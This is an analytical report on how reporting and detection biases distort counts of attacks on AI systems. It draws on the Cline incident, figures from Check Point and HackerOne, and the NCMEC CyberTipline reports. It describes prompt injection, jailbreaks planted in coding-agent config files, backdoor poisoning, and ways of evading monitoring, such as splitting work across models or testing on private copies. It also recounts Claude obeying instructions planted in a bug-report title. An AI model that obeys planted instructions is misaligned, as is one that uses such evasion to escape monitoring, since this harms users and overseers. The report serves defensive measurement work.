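# Inferring AI Threat Trends from Incident Reports under Reporting and Selection Bias

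## Attacks on AI systems and who reports them

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system, or the software and accounts around it, act against the interests of the people who run or use it. Such attacks became a practical worry once companies connected language models (programs that read and write text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) to email, documents, code and business software. AI companies, security firms, researchers, volunteers and governments now keep records of these attacks, and many of the published totals are rising.

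In July 2026 the security company Check Point announced that "indirect prompt injection is on the rise". Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an AI system will read and follow them. The evidence in Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) is a monthly detection rate from the company's own monitoring. Between March and May, the rate for long malicious passages rose about fivefold, to nearly 1% of the prompts observed, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly flat.

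The headline follows from those numbers only if three things are true. The monitoring software must have applied the same standard in May as in March, since an update that recognises more long passages would raise the rate even if attackers did nothing different. The customers whose traffic Check Point saw must have been doing much the same things in both months. And outsiders must have planted the long passages, which Check Point infers from their length because instructions hidden in outside content tend to arrive in bigger blocks. Even then, the rise may not mean that attackers are trying more often, as most readers will assume. Check Point's researchers note that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox) had become more common, and that the prompts they process had grown to include whole web pages, documents and the output of other tools. Agents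 that read more will run into more planted instructions, even if nobody is planting more of them.

The headline may well be right all the same.

### The main kinds of attack

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous block of text, with no hard line between them, as Check Point Research explains. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can therefore try to give it orders, either by typing them in directly or by leaving them somewhere the system will look, which is called indirect injection. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a test in which an email with malicious instructions got Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant to reveal a user's sensitive information without the user knowing. The people who do this need not be criminals. Microsoft found more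 than 50 prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, defines prompt injection more widely, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). Under that definition, a user can cause a prompt injection by accident.

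Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its maker's safety rules, and the attacker is usually the user. The older method is prompting, for instance by asking the model to play a character with no restrictions or by leading up to a forbidden request with harmless-looking questions. A more durable method targets coding agents, which load certain configuration files at the start of every session and treat them as authoritative. An attacker who writes the jailbreak into one of these files doesn't have to repeat it in later sessions. Check Point reports that criminal forums now sell ready-made files containing jailbreaks.

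Distillation is a standard technique in which developers train one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. It is called illicit distillation when a rival copies someone else's model this way against the owner's terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has accused Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. Each question in such a campaign can look like ordinary use, so the copying shows only in the pattern of questions.

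Running a large language model (LLM) costs money, so thieves can resell stolen logins and access keys, a trade called "LLMjacking". In one campaign, thieves collected AI logins from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left open to the internet. Buyers use the model without paying for the computing, and their activity appears to come from the legitimate account holder.

Some attacks use poisoned or vulnerable components, the parts an AI system is built from. Attackers can tamper with the training data, and Check Point cites a late-2025 finding that around 250 malicious documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. They can also upload add-ons that contain an attack, as in a campaign that placed 44 malicious "skills" in a store for the OpenClaw agent, where users downloaded them over 12,500 times. Or they may find an accidental flaw, such as one in Ollama,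 a program for running models on one's own machines, that left roughly 300,000 servers leaking prompts and keys to anyone who sent the right requests.

### Misuse, and why reports mix it in

Misuse is the use of a working AI system to harm someone else, for example by having it write malware or run a scam. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported that AI-enabled cyber-attacks had nearly doubled in a year. That figure is about misuse and is not evidence of how often people attack AI systems, although "AI attacks" could refer to either.

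Companies have understandable reasons for reporting attacks on AI systems together with misuse of AI. Microsoft (2026) calls AI "both a tool and a target" for attackers, and customers have to defend against both. A single operation also often involves both. Check Point describes a breach of several Mexican government agencies in which the intruder pasted a jailbreak into a configuration file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then used the agent against the agencies. The jailbreak was an attack on Anthropic's system, and the break-in was misuse. An AI company's investigators will tend to find both in the same account records, so they have reason to report both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance, alongside the accusations of model copying.

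To find a trend in attacks on AI systems, a reader therefore has to sort the cases and decide whether to count an operation like the Mexican one as one event or two.

### What counts as an incident

Sources of AI incident reports differ in which events they record as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts alleged harm and "near harm". The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, accepts events that could cause harm, but only if they have become public.

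If a filter blocks a hidden instruction telling an agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger, the filter's maker logs a detection. Under the OECD's definitions, this is not an incident because nobody was harmed, but it might be a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database could accept it as a near miss if somebody wrote it up. Most government reporting rules would not count it at all.

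### Who keeps the records

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports voluntarily, as do security firms such as Check Point, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. What counts as one entry varies. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, each entry is a case study of an operation that staff shut down, picked from what the company called the "most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, in a statement carried by the broadcaster WDBO. In another Anthropic dataset, each entry is one of 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. In Check Point's figures, each entry is a flagged prompt.

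Incident databases collect events that have become public, mostly through the news. They include the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news media. Each entry covers one event, which may include more than one harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that some entries in the AI Incident Database hold hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Submission is voluntary, and members of the public can send cases to AIAAIC and to the AI Incident Database, which runs a leaderboard to encourage them. Companies have no say in whether their cases appear.

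The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue is the public list of known software flaws. Organisations that the programme authorises, many of them software makers, issue the records, and researchers who find flaws mostly report them by choice. Each record describes a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. For example, CVE-2025-59536, found by Check Point's researchers, concerns a hidden setting that could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened a project. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* identifies 6,086 records from 2018 to 2025 of flaws that directly affect AI systems.

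Some governments require companies to report serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to notify national authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and it places a similar duty on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California gives developers of frontier (the most advanced) models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. New York has adopted California's definition for a law that applies from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026. These rules cover harms and, in a few cases, grave dangers, so companies must report an attack only if it causes one. Under California's law, for example, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if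 it results in death or bodily injury. Neither the EU nor California requires anyone to make the reports public.

Each entry in a survey is one person's answer, and taking part is voluntary. HackerOne (2026), whose programmes let organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their software, surveyed 111 security leaders and 408 security researchers for its latest annual report. It warns that the sample of leaders is not directly comparable with earlier years. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications also relies partly on the opinions of practitioners, who put prompt injection first for the third year running in August 2026. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP, quoted by Coker, explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. Practitioners may also worry about prompt injection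 more than its record so far warrants, and the ranking does not show which explanation is right.

Sensors record attacks without anyone having to report them. Some are filters on live traffic, like Check Point's. Others are honeypots, which are decoy services with no real users. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a fleet of fake AI services spread across several cloud providers. A decoy logs everyone who connects to it, but its owner chooses what to publish. An entry is often a session, meaning one connection by one visitor. The security company GreyNoise logged over 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that 80,469 of them belonged to a single 11-day campaign. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind another campaign in the same data. Researchers can also scan the web for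 attacks. One scan of 1.2 billion web addresses, cited by Check Point, found about 15,300 planted instructions. Each entry in that scan is a piece of text on a page, whether or not any AI system has read it.

### Count, exposure and rate

If the police in a town log 100 stolen bicycles one year and 200 the next, the count of thefts has doubled. But if the town built cycle lanes in between, and the number of bicycles parked on its streets rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the rate of thefts per parked bicycle has halved, from one in 100 to one in 200. The number of parked bicycles is the exposure, meaning how much opportunity thieves have. A police chief deciding how many officers to assign needs the count, but a cyclist deciding whether to leave a bicycle at the station needs the rate and would be wrong to be alarmed by the count.

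For AI systems, exposure might be the number of users, sessions or deployed agents, and the attack rate is the number of attacks per user, session or agent. Mengesha and colleagues, who study harms in general, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and point out that for most AI harms nobody publishes the figures needed to measure it. Where such figures exist, they can make a trend look considerably different. HackerOne (2025) announced a 540% surge in prompt-injection flaws reported on its platform, in a year when adoption of its AI programmes grew by 270%. That is 6.4 times as many flaws and 3.7 times as many programmes, so if both percentages cover the same period, reports per programme rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. These reports count flaws found by paid researchers, not attacks.

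Check Point's fivefold rise is in attacks per prompt, so growth in the number of prompts cannot explain it, but growth in their size might. Suppose one in every thousand outside documents always carries a planted instruction. An agent that reads one document per prompt will meet an instruction in 0.1% of its prompts, and if it starts reading five, that share rises to about 0.5%. The attack rate per prompt has then risen about fivefold, although the rate per document has not changed.

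## What a reported count is made of

Exposure and attack rate together determine how many attacks occur, but not how many reach a published count. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an event must pass to appear. Someone must be able to detect that something went wrong (detection) and recognise that an AI system was involved (attribution). Someone must make a record, and the record must survive (recording). It must then reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definitions (scope).

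The list of reported incidents covers many kinds of harm, from car crashes to biased credit scores. Attacks are harder to trace than most because attackers don't disclose them and failed attempts tend to go unreported.

### One attack, six filters

Cline is a coding assistant that developers install on their own machines. In early 2026 its makers were using Claude to sort the bug reports that members of the public posted on GitHub. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs an attack that began on 28 January, when somebody posted a bug report whose title contained instructions for Claude. Claude followed them, and after some further steps the attacker had the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February the attacker used them to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed the OpenClaw agent on the user's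 machine. The unauthorised version was available for eight hours.

The attack could have been detected from the planted instructions in January or the rogue release in February. The instructions were visible for about five minutes before the attacker closed the bug report and changed its title to "user error". The release was much easier to spot. StepSecurity, a security company that monitors the public registry where such tools are published, flagged it 14 minutes after it went up. If the attacker had stolen the credentials but never used them, StepSecurity would have had no release to flag.

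The AI's part in the Cline incident was nearly missed. Cline's public notice described an unauthorised publication of low severity, which sounds like an ordinary case of stolen credentials, and someone compiling a list of attacks on AI systems could easily have passed over it. Bargury found the AI's part by working backwards from the release to the January bug report. By then the bug report was gone from GitHub, and a copy survived only because an independent archive records public activity on the site. The attacker had also deleted code files, which Bargury could not recover. No such archive exists for an assistant that reads a company's private email.

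A security researcher, Adnan Khan, found the weakness before the attacker did and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January. Khan wrote three more times, got no answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline fixed the flaw about half an hour later, but the attacker already had the credentials. After the rogue release, Cline published a notice and a post-mortem. It would have had difficulty keeping the incident quiet, since anyone could inspect the package.

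The AI Incident Database then recorded the case as *Incident 1680*. The entry links five reports: two from Cline, one from Khan and two from security companies. The case fits that database's scope, but it is harder to decide whether it belongs in a collection that requires actual harm, as the OECD does. OpenClaw is not malicious, Cline found no evidence that the release exposed user data, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact low. The attacker's aim is also unclear. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a bug hunter's demonstration better than a malicious campaign, so the case might also be left out of a collection that excludes research tests.

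The attack passed every filter, but its entry does not fully match what happened. The entry carries the date of the release, so a monthly chart shows the attack in February, although Claude followed the planted instructions in January. The attack also appears as a single entry, although the same account opened a series of test bug reports over four days.

This attack is unusual in that anyone can follow it from start to finish, because the project, its bug reports and its software were public, one researcher had already described the flaw, and another had time to investigate. The same attack on an assistant that sorts a private company's support tickets would probably go undetected or unattributed, and nobody outside the company would hear of it.

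### The count as a product

An attack's inclusion probability is its chance of getting through all six filters. It is the product of six pass rates, each measured among the attacks that got through the earlier filters. The rates have to be measured this way because the filters are related. For example, an attack that a researcher notices is also more likely to end up in a blog post. Even when each filter passes most of the attacks that reach it, the six together can remove most attacks. If each passes 68%, about 10% of attacks get through all six, and if each passes 82%, about 30% do.

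The count then follows from three quantities:

expected count = exposure × attack rate × inclusion probability

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, there is one attack a year for every thousand users, and one attack in ten is counted. That makes 1,000 attacks and an expected count of 100, meaning the average over many years just like this one. If the attacks are independent, the actual count will usually be between about 80 and 120. It can vary much more when attacks come in campaigns, as they often do. This calculation also leaves out false alarms, which add to the count when no attack has occurred.

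The next year brings 300 reports. Any row below the first in this table would produce them.

| What happened | Users | Attacks per 1,000 users | Attacks | Inclusion probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Attackers strike each user more often | 1 million | 3 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| More people use the chatbot | 3 million | 1 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
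| More attacks come to light | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| A mixture | 4 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |

The risk to users differs across these cases. When attackers strike each user three times as often, every user is in more danger and the operator needs better defences. When the number of users triples, each user is as safe as before, but the operator's investigators have three times the work. When more attacks come to light, the risk to users is also unchanged, and the company now knows about 300 of its 1,000 attacks, up from 100, which is good news. In the mixture, the risk to each user has halved even though reports tripled.

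### Why counts alone cannot separate the three

The 300 reports could have come from any of the rows, and collecting more reports of the same kind would not show which. Statisticians know this problem well from other fields. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) explains that a reported count could come from many events with a low reporting rate or from few events with a high one.

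A company that knows its exposure, such as its number of users, can divide the reported count by it, but the result is still the attack rate multiplied by the inclusion probability. The apparent rise in flaw reports per programme on HackerOne's platform, for example, could mean that the software had more flaws or that researchers looked harder.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved the point for a more homely kind of incident, the damaged street trees that New Yorkers report to the city. In their model, incidents occur at some rate, and while an incident lasts, people report it at some other rate. An incident that attracts one report every ten days on average, and lasts ten days, has a 63% chance that somebody reports it at least once. If it lasts one day, the chance is about 10%. The city therefore sees incidents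 at the true rate multiplied by this chance, and the number of reported incidents cannot reveal either factor without outside knowledge of the other. (The same arithmetic explains why it matters that Cline's attacker cleaned up after five minutes.)

They also ran a simulation to measure the error in estimating reporting speed from the number of reported incidents. It covered five kinds of incident that occurred at different rates, but people reported them all at the same speed, 2 on the model's scale. The estimates ranged from 1.2 for the rarest kind to 6.0 for the most common, because the method treated a higher rate of incidents as faster reporting.

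Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using repeat reports. The first call about a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and the number of further calls before a crew arrives shows how quickly people report such things. That speed can be used to estimate how many trees nobody reported. In the simulation, this method gave estimates very close to 2 for all five kinds.

The method needs callers who act independently. Several news articles often cover the same AI incident, but a second article often exists because of the first. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, merged 602 candidate entries into 487 by removing duplicates. They warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because the registry's sources overlap and are not a random sample.

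The other option is to take an estimate of the inclusion probability from an outside source. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) corrects Brazil's tuberculosis figures using a World Health Organization estimate of the share of cases that get reported. Its simulations show that if the outside estimate is far off, the corrected counts will probably be wrong too. No comparable organization supplies such an estimate for attacks on AI systems.

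### When a constant bias cancels

A trend asks for less than a total does. To compare two years, divide one count by the other:

growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in attack rate × growth in inclusion probability

Growth here means the later figure divided by the earlier one, so any factor that stays the same cancels out. A source that catches only 1% of attacks in both years will still show the right percentage increase. Mengesha and colleagues use this when they argue that trends are more reliable than totals, provided the measurement protocol stays fixed. The reported increase in the number of attacks will still be too low. In the first two ways of reaching 300 reports, attacks and reports both tripled, but the 200 extra reports left out 1,800 of the 2,000 extra attacks.

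The condition is also stricter than it looks, because the inclusion probability is an average over all attacks, so it changes when the mix of attacks changes. Suppose that 30% of attacks on coding agents and 5% of attacks on chatbots reach the count every year. In the first year there are 200 attacks on agents and 800 on chatbots, which gives 60 + 40 = 100 reports. In the second year there are 600 attacks on agents and 400 on chatbots, which gives 180 + 20 = 200 reports. Reports have doubled, although the total number of attacks is the same and nobody has changed how they detect or report attacks.

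Small changes in the filters also matter, because they multiply. If an attack's chance of getting through each of the six filters rises by a fifth, the count roughly triples (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99), even though no single filter has changed enough to attract much notice.

The inclusion probability for attacks on AI systems is almost certainly not constant over a year or more, because the mix of attacks shifts as companies deploy more agents. Attacks on a coding agent through public code and public bug reports leave evidence that strangers can see, unlike attacks through a private chat window.

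Monitoring is changing too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria for detecting and reporting may shift over time. California's reporting rule also gives developers a reason they lacked before to investigate incidents and keep records, so official figures could rise while public databases stay flat.

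Public attention may be the hardest to deal with, because it can push news-based counts up or down. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, interest in AI brings more incidents into the news at the same time as usage grows, so incidents seem to rise with usage even if they don't. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering individual cases, and under-reporting grows. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds Google search trends to its model to try to separate a real rise in risk from a spike in attention. This is sensible, but search trends measure public interest, and trade publications may not choose their stories on that basis.

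A constant bias is most plausible over a few weeks or months, with one detector, one set of rules and a stable group of customers. If the bias may have changed, a limit on the size of that change still bounds the trend in attacks. For example, if reports triple and there is good reason to think that the inclusion probability at most doubled, then attacks rose by at least half.

### Why percentages have the same problem

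Many threat reports give shares instead of totals, such as the percentage of attacks that caused serious harm. Using shares corrects only for factors that inflate severe and mild cases by the same proportion, such as growth in the number of users.

The filters, however, do not treat severe and mild cases alike. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of severe cases for each mild one. The count contains the severe attacks multiplied by their inclusion probability, and the mild attacks multiplied by theirs. Dividing one by the other gives:

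observed odds = true odds × (inclusion probability of severe cases ÷ inclusion probability of mild cases)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks are severe, and half of the severe ones and a tenth of the mild ones reach the count. The count then includes 50 severe and 90 mild cases, so 36% of recorded attacks are severe, although the true figure is 10%. The next year, the company publishes more of its minor cases to be more open, and 30% of mild attacks reach the count. The count now includes 50 severe and 270 mild cases, so the severe share drops to 16%. A journalist could report that attacks are becoming less dangerous, even though they are the same as the year before.

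The share is correct only if the two inclusion probabilities are equal. A trend in the odds requires only that the ratio of those probabilities stay constant. That condition is easier to meet, but changes in products, monitoring and law can also break it.

Evidence from several fields suggests that the two probabilities are seldom equal. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers report hazardous tree problems much faster than other tree problems. Mengesha and colleagues found that in Verizon's yearly data on security incidents at large financial firms, 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. They doubt that hackers succeed nearly every time. These firms must disclose breaches but probably handle lesser incidents in-house, where Verizon's sources never see them. Reporting distorts other kinds of share too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that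 incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that they capture sudden, alarming events more often than harm that builds up slowly.

The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, which include accidents as well as attacks, and 184 of them (38%) involved real harm to somebody. That share depends almost entirely on how each event became public. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks observed in the wild or failures with no attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of responsibly disclosed flaws or demonstrations by researchers. The 38% therefore mainly reflects how many researchers published and how many victims came forward.

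One prolific publisher can change the share of reports that involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues also looked at a narrower set of 336 records, in which a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24% of these involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. If the site stopped publishing for a year, agents would appear more dangerous even if their behavior had not changed.

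Comparisons between groups go wrong in the same way. In the narrower set, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records were researchers' demonstrations or disclosed flaws, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue and gave every group the same mix of disclosure routes, the share with real harm was 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records, so it can't show that autonomy makes no difference, but it removes most of the evidence for a difference in these records.

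## How changes in detection change the count

Detection is the first of the six filters, and a company can change it in an afternoon by updating software. Even if the update improves detection, it may make this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's.

### How companies find attacks

Most automated detection relies on classifiers, programs that score each prompt, answer or session by how closely it resembles known abuse and flag anything above a threshold. No other method can cover every conversation on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Classifiers do worst on material unlike their training examples, so an attacker who uses a new technique, or spreads a forbidden request over a week of innocuous questions, may stay under the threshold. Hash matching, a simpler method, compares a fingerprint of each file with a library of fingerprints from files that people have already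 identified. OpenAI uses hash matching to find known child abuse images and a classifier to find new ones.

Investigators usually start from a lead, such as one flagged account, and look for other accounts that share its payment details, network addresses or habits. They can recognise a campaign, such as illicit distillation, from requests that a classifier would treat as unconnected. But their time is limited, so a company that doubles its team will probably find more attacks even if attackers do nothing new. Investigators are also unlikely to find an attacker with no connection to a lead. A collection of banned accounts, such as the 832 that Anthropic studied, includes only accounts that one company's monitoring could detect.

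Victims, security researchers, other companies and the police also send tips. A tip can expose an attack that the company's own monitoring missed, if some part of it was visible to outsiders.

### What monitoring cannot see

Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its trained weights) and run it on a private machine, where the developer cannot see the prompts or detect a jailbreak. An attacker can also test 500 versions of a hidden instruction on a private copy and then send only the best one to a company's hosted assistant, leaving one attempt in the company's logs. Similarly, if a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers to sort its email, and a malicious email takes control of the model, only the firm has any record.

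Other attacks leave nothing for monitoring software to recognise, even when it observes them. An assistant that follows a planted instruction to recommend a certain supplier produces an ordinary-looking recommendation. The page that held the instruction may change the next day, much as Cline's attacker retitled the bug report after five minutes. Some business customers also have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of their prompts, so nobody can check them later.

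An attacker can also split the work among different companies' models, for example by using one to write a malicious email, another to translate it and a third to sort the stolen files. Each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. If none of them recognises the attack, it is missing from every count, and if all three do, it may appear as three operations in their threat reports.

These blind spots make a falling count hard to interpret. If a company's new classifier catches more people, some of them will move to a competitor or to a private model, and the company's count will drop. The drop is real for that company's service but may not mean there are fewer attacks overall.

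### When better detection lowers the count

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works on the activity it monitors. Sensitivity is the share of malicious cases it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A detector with 60% sensitivity misses four in ten malicious cases, and one with 99.9% specificity wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent cases.

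Even a rate of one in a thousand can matter, because innocent accounts far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the company replaces its detector with a better one.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 999 | 100 |
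| Total flagged | 1,599 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 90% |

The number of flagged accounts falls by more than a third, even though the number of attackers is unchanged and the company catches 50% more of them. The total falls because most of the accounts the old detector flagged were legitimate, and the new detector makes far fewer such mistakes. Even if the number of malicious accounts had risen by half, to 1,500, the new detector would flag about 1,450 accounts, and the company's yearly total would still have fallen.

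The result reverses if staff check every flag and discard the wrong ones before the company publishes its count. The count rises from 600 to 900, so the upgrade looks like a 50% increase in attacks. To interpret either change, a reader must know whether the company counted flags before or after human review.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the flags to the true number. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for it in 1978:

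true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the old detector, the flagged share is 0.1599% of accounts. The numerator is this share minus the 0.1% that the detector would flag if every account were innocent, which leaves 0.0599%. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.599, the amount by which being malicious raises an account's chance of a flag. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.1%, or 1,000 accounts. The same calculation with the new detector's numbers also gives 1,000, so the false decline disappears.

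The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for rare events the specificity matters far more than the sensitivity. Suppose the company believes the old detector's sensitivity is 50% when it is really 60%. The estimate becomes 1,200, which is wrong but usable. If it instead believes the specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%, the estimate jumps to about 1,830. If it believes 99.85%, the estimate falls to about 165, and at 99.8% it is negative. An error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make the estimate miss most of the attackers or include hundreds who don't exist, and few companies are likely to know their specificity that precisely.

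Sensitivity is harder to measure, because investigators have to find the attackers that the detector missed. The old detector left 400 malicious accounts among 998,401 unflagged ones, so if staff investigated 10,000 unflagged accounts at random, they would find about four. Staging test attacks takes less work, but testers can only stage attacks that they have thought of. Sensitivity also declines as attackers learn what triggers a flag, so last year's figure may not hold this year. The formula covers only the accounts that the detector monitors, so it can't estimate attacks on private machines or in products where the company hasn't installed the detector.

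### The NCMEC reports

The best-documented example of detection driving a count comes from the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. Technology companies must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. For half a year, most people who quoted these figures took them to show that misuse of such systems was growing explosively.

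In July 2025, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet*, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of the year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and OpenAI 75,000. The Times issued a correction a day later, which Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes as adding that the reports also covered "A.I. attempts to create material". The corrected article was still far from describing what Amazon had found. NCMEC then published a blog post about an "alarming increase" without breaking the number down, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

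The confusion began with the CyberTipline's standard form, which has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. According to the technical documentation, a company that ticks the box believes the file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies also ticked it when a user had typed a request for abuse material and received nothing, when a user had uploaded an existing photograph as part of a prompt, or when the company had found an old photograph in the data it was collecting to train a model. Companies could explain why in a free-text field, but a company that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may leave it blank. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, interviewed NCMEC in February 2025 and says that it already knew companies used the box in different ways.

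Amazon collects images and videos from the public web to train its models, and it scans them against a database of known abuse material before using them. In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), described what the 380,000 reports contained. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The matches were to photographs and videos of real victims, and the company had removed them before training. It also said it had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced many false positives.

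NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had not included the file or even its fingerprint. NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's statement that, when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that nobody would be able to act on the reports.

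The number of false positives came out in April 2026, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Amazon about the reports. Amazon (2026) said that it had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that its staff had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The arithmetic of the two detectors also applies at a much larger scale. Amazon says in its yearly account of this work that it scanned "billions" of items. Even if that means only two billion, the scan wrongly flagged fewer than six in every 10,000 innocent items, a specificity above 99.9%. But abuse material was so rare in the data that wrong flags outnumbered correct ones by 250 to one. By contrast, child-protection hotlines sent Amazon 676 tips that year, and 595 were correct.

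The scan's sensitivity is unknown. It matched files against a library of known material, so it would seldom recognise a newly made AI image. Amazon's result is therefore not evidence that the web contains few such images.

Amazon employees now confirm matches from the public web before the company files a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). This change is a series break. If the web contains as much known abuse material in 2026 as in 2025, and Amazon scans as much of the web, its reports will fall from about 1.1 million to a few thousand. Someone who didn't know about the change could attribute this fall of more than 99% to a new law or to Amazon's models.

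### What remains without Amazon

Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, roughly six times the 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC has sorted these remaining reports by what they describe.

| What the reports describe, excluding Amazon's | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users who altered or engaged with an abuse file using AI, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little detail to say what it was | more than 133,000 |
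| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies identified in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, which is 70,000 short. The missing reports probably also have too little detail. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 cases. Using that figure brings the total to about 400,000. AI's role would then be unknown in about half of the remaining reports.

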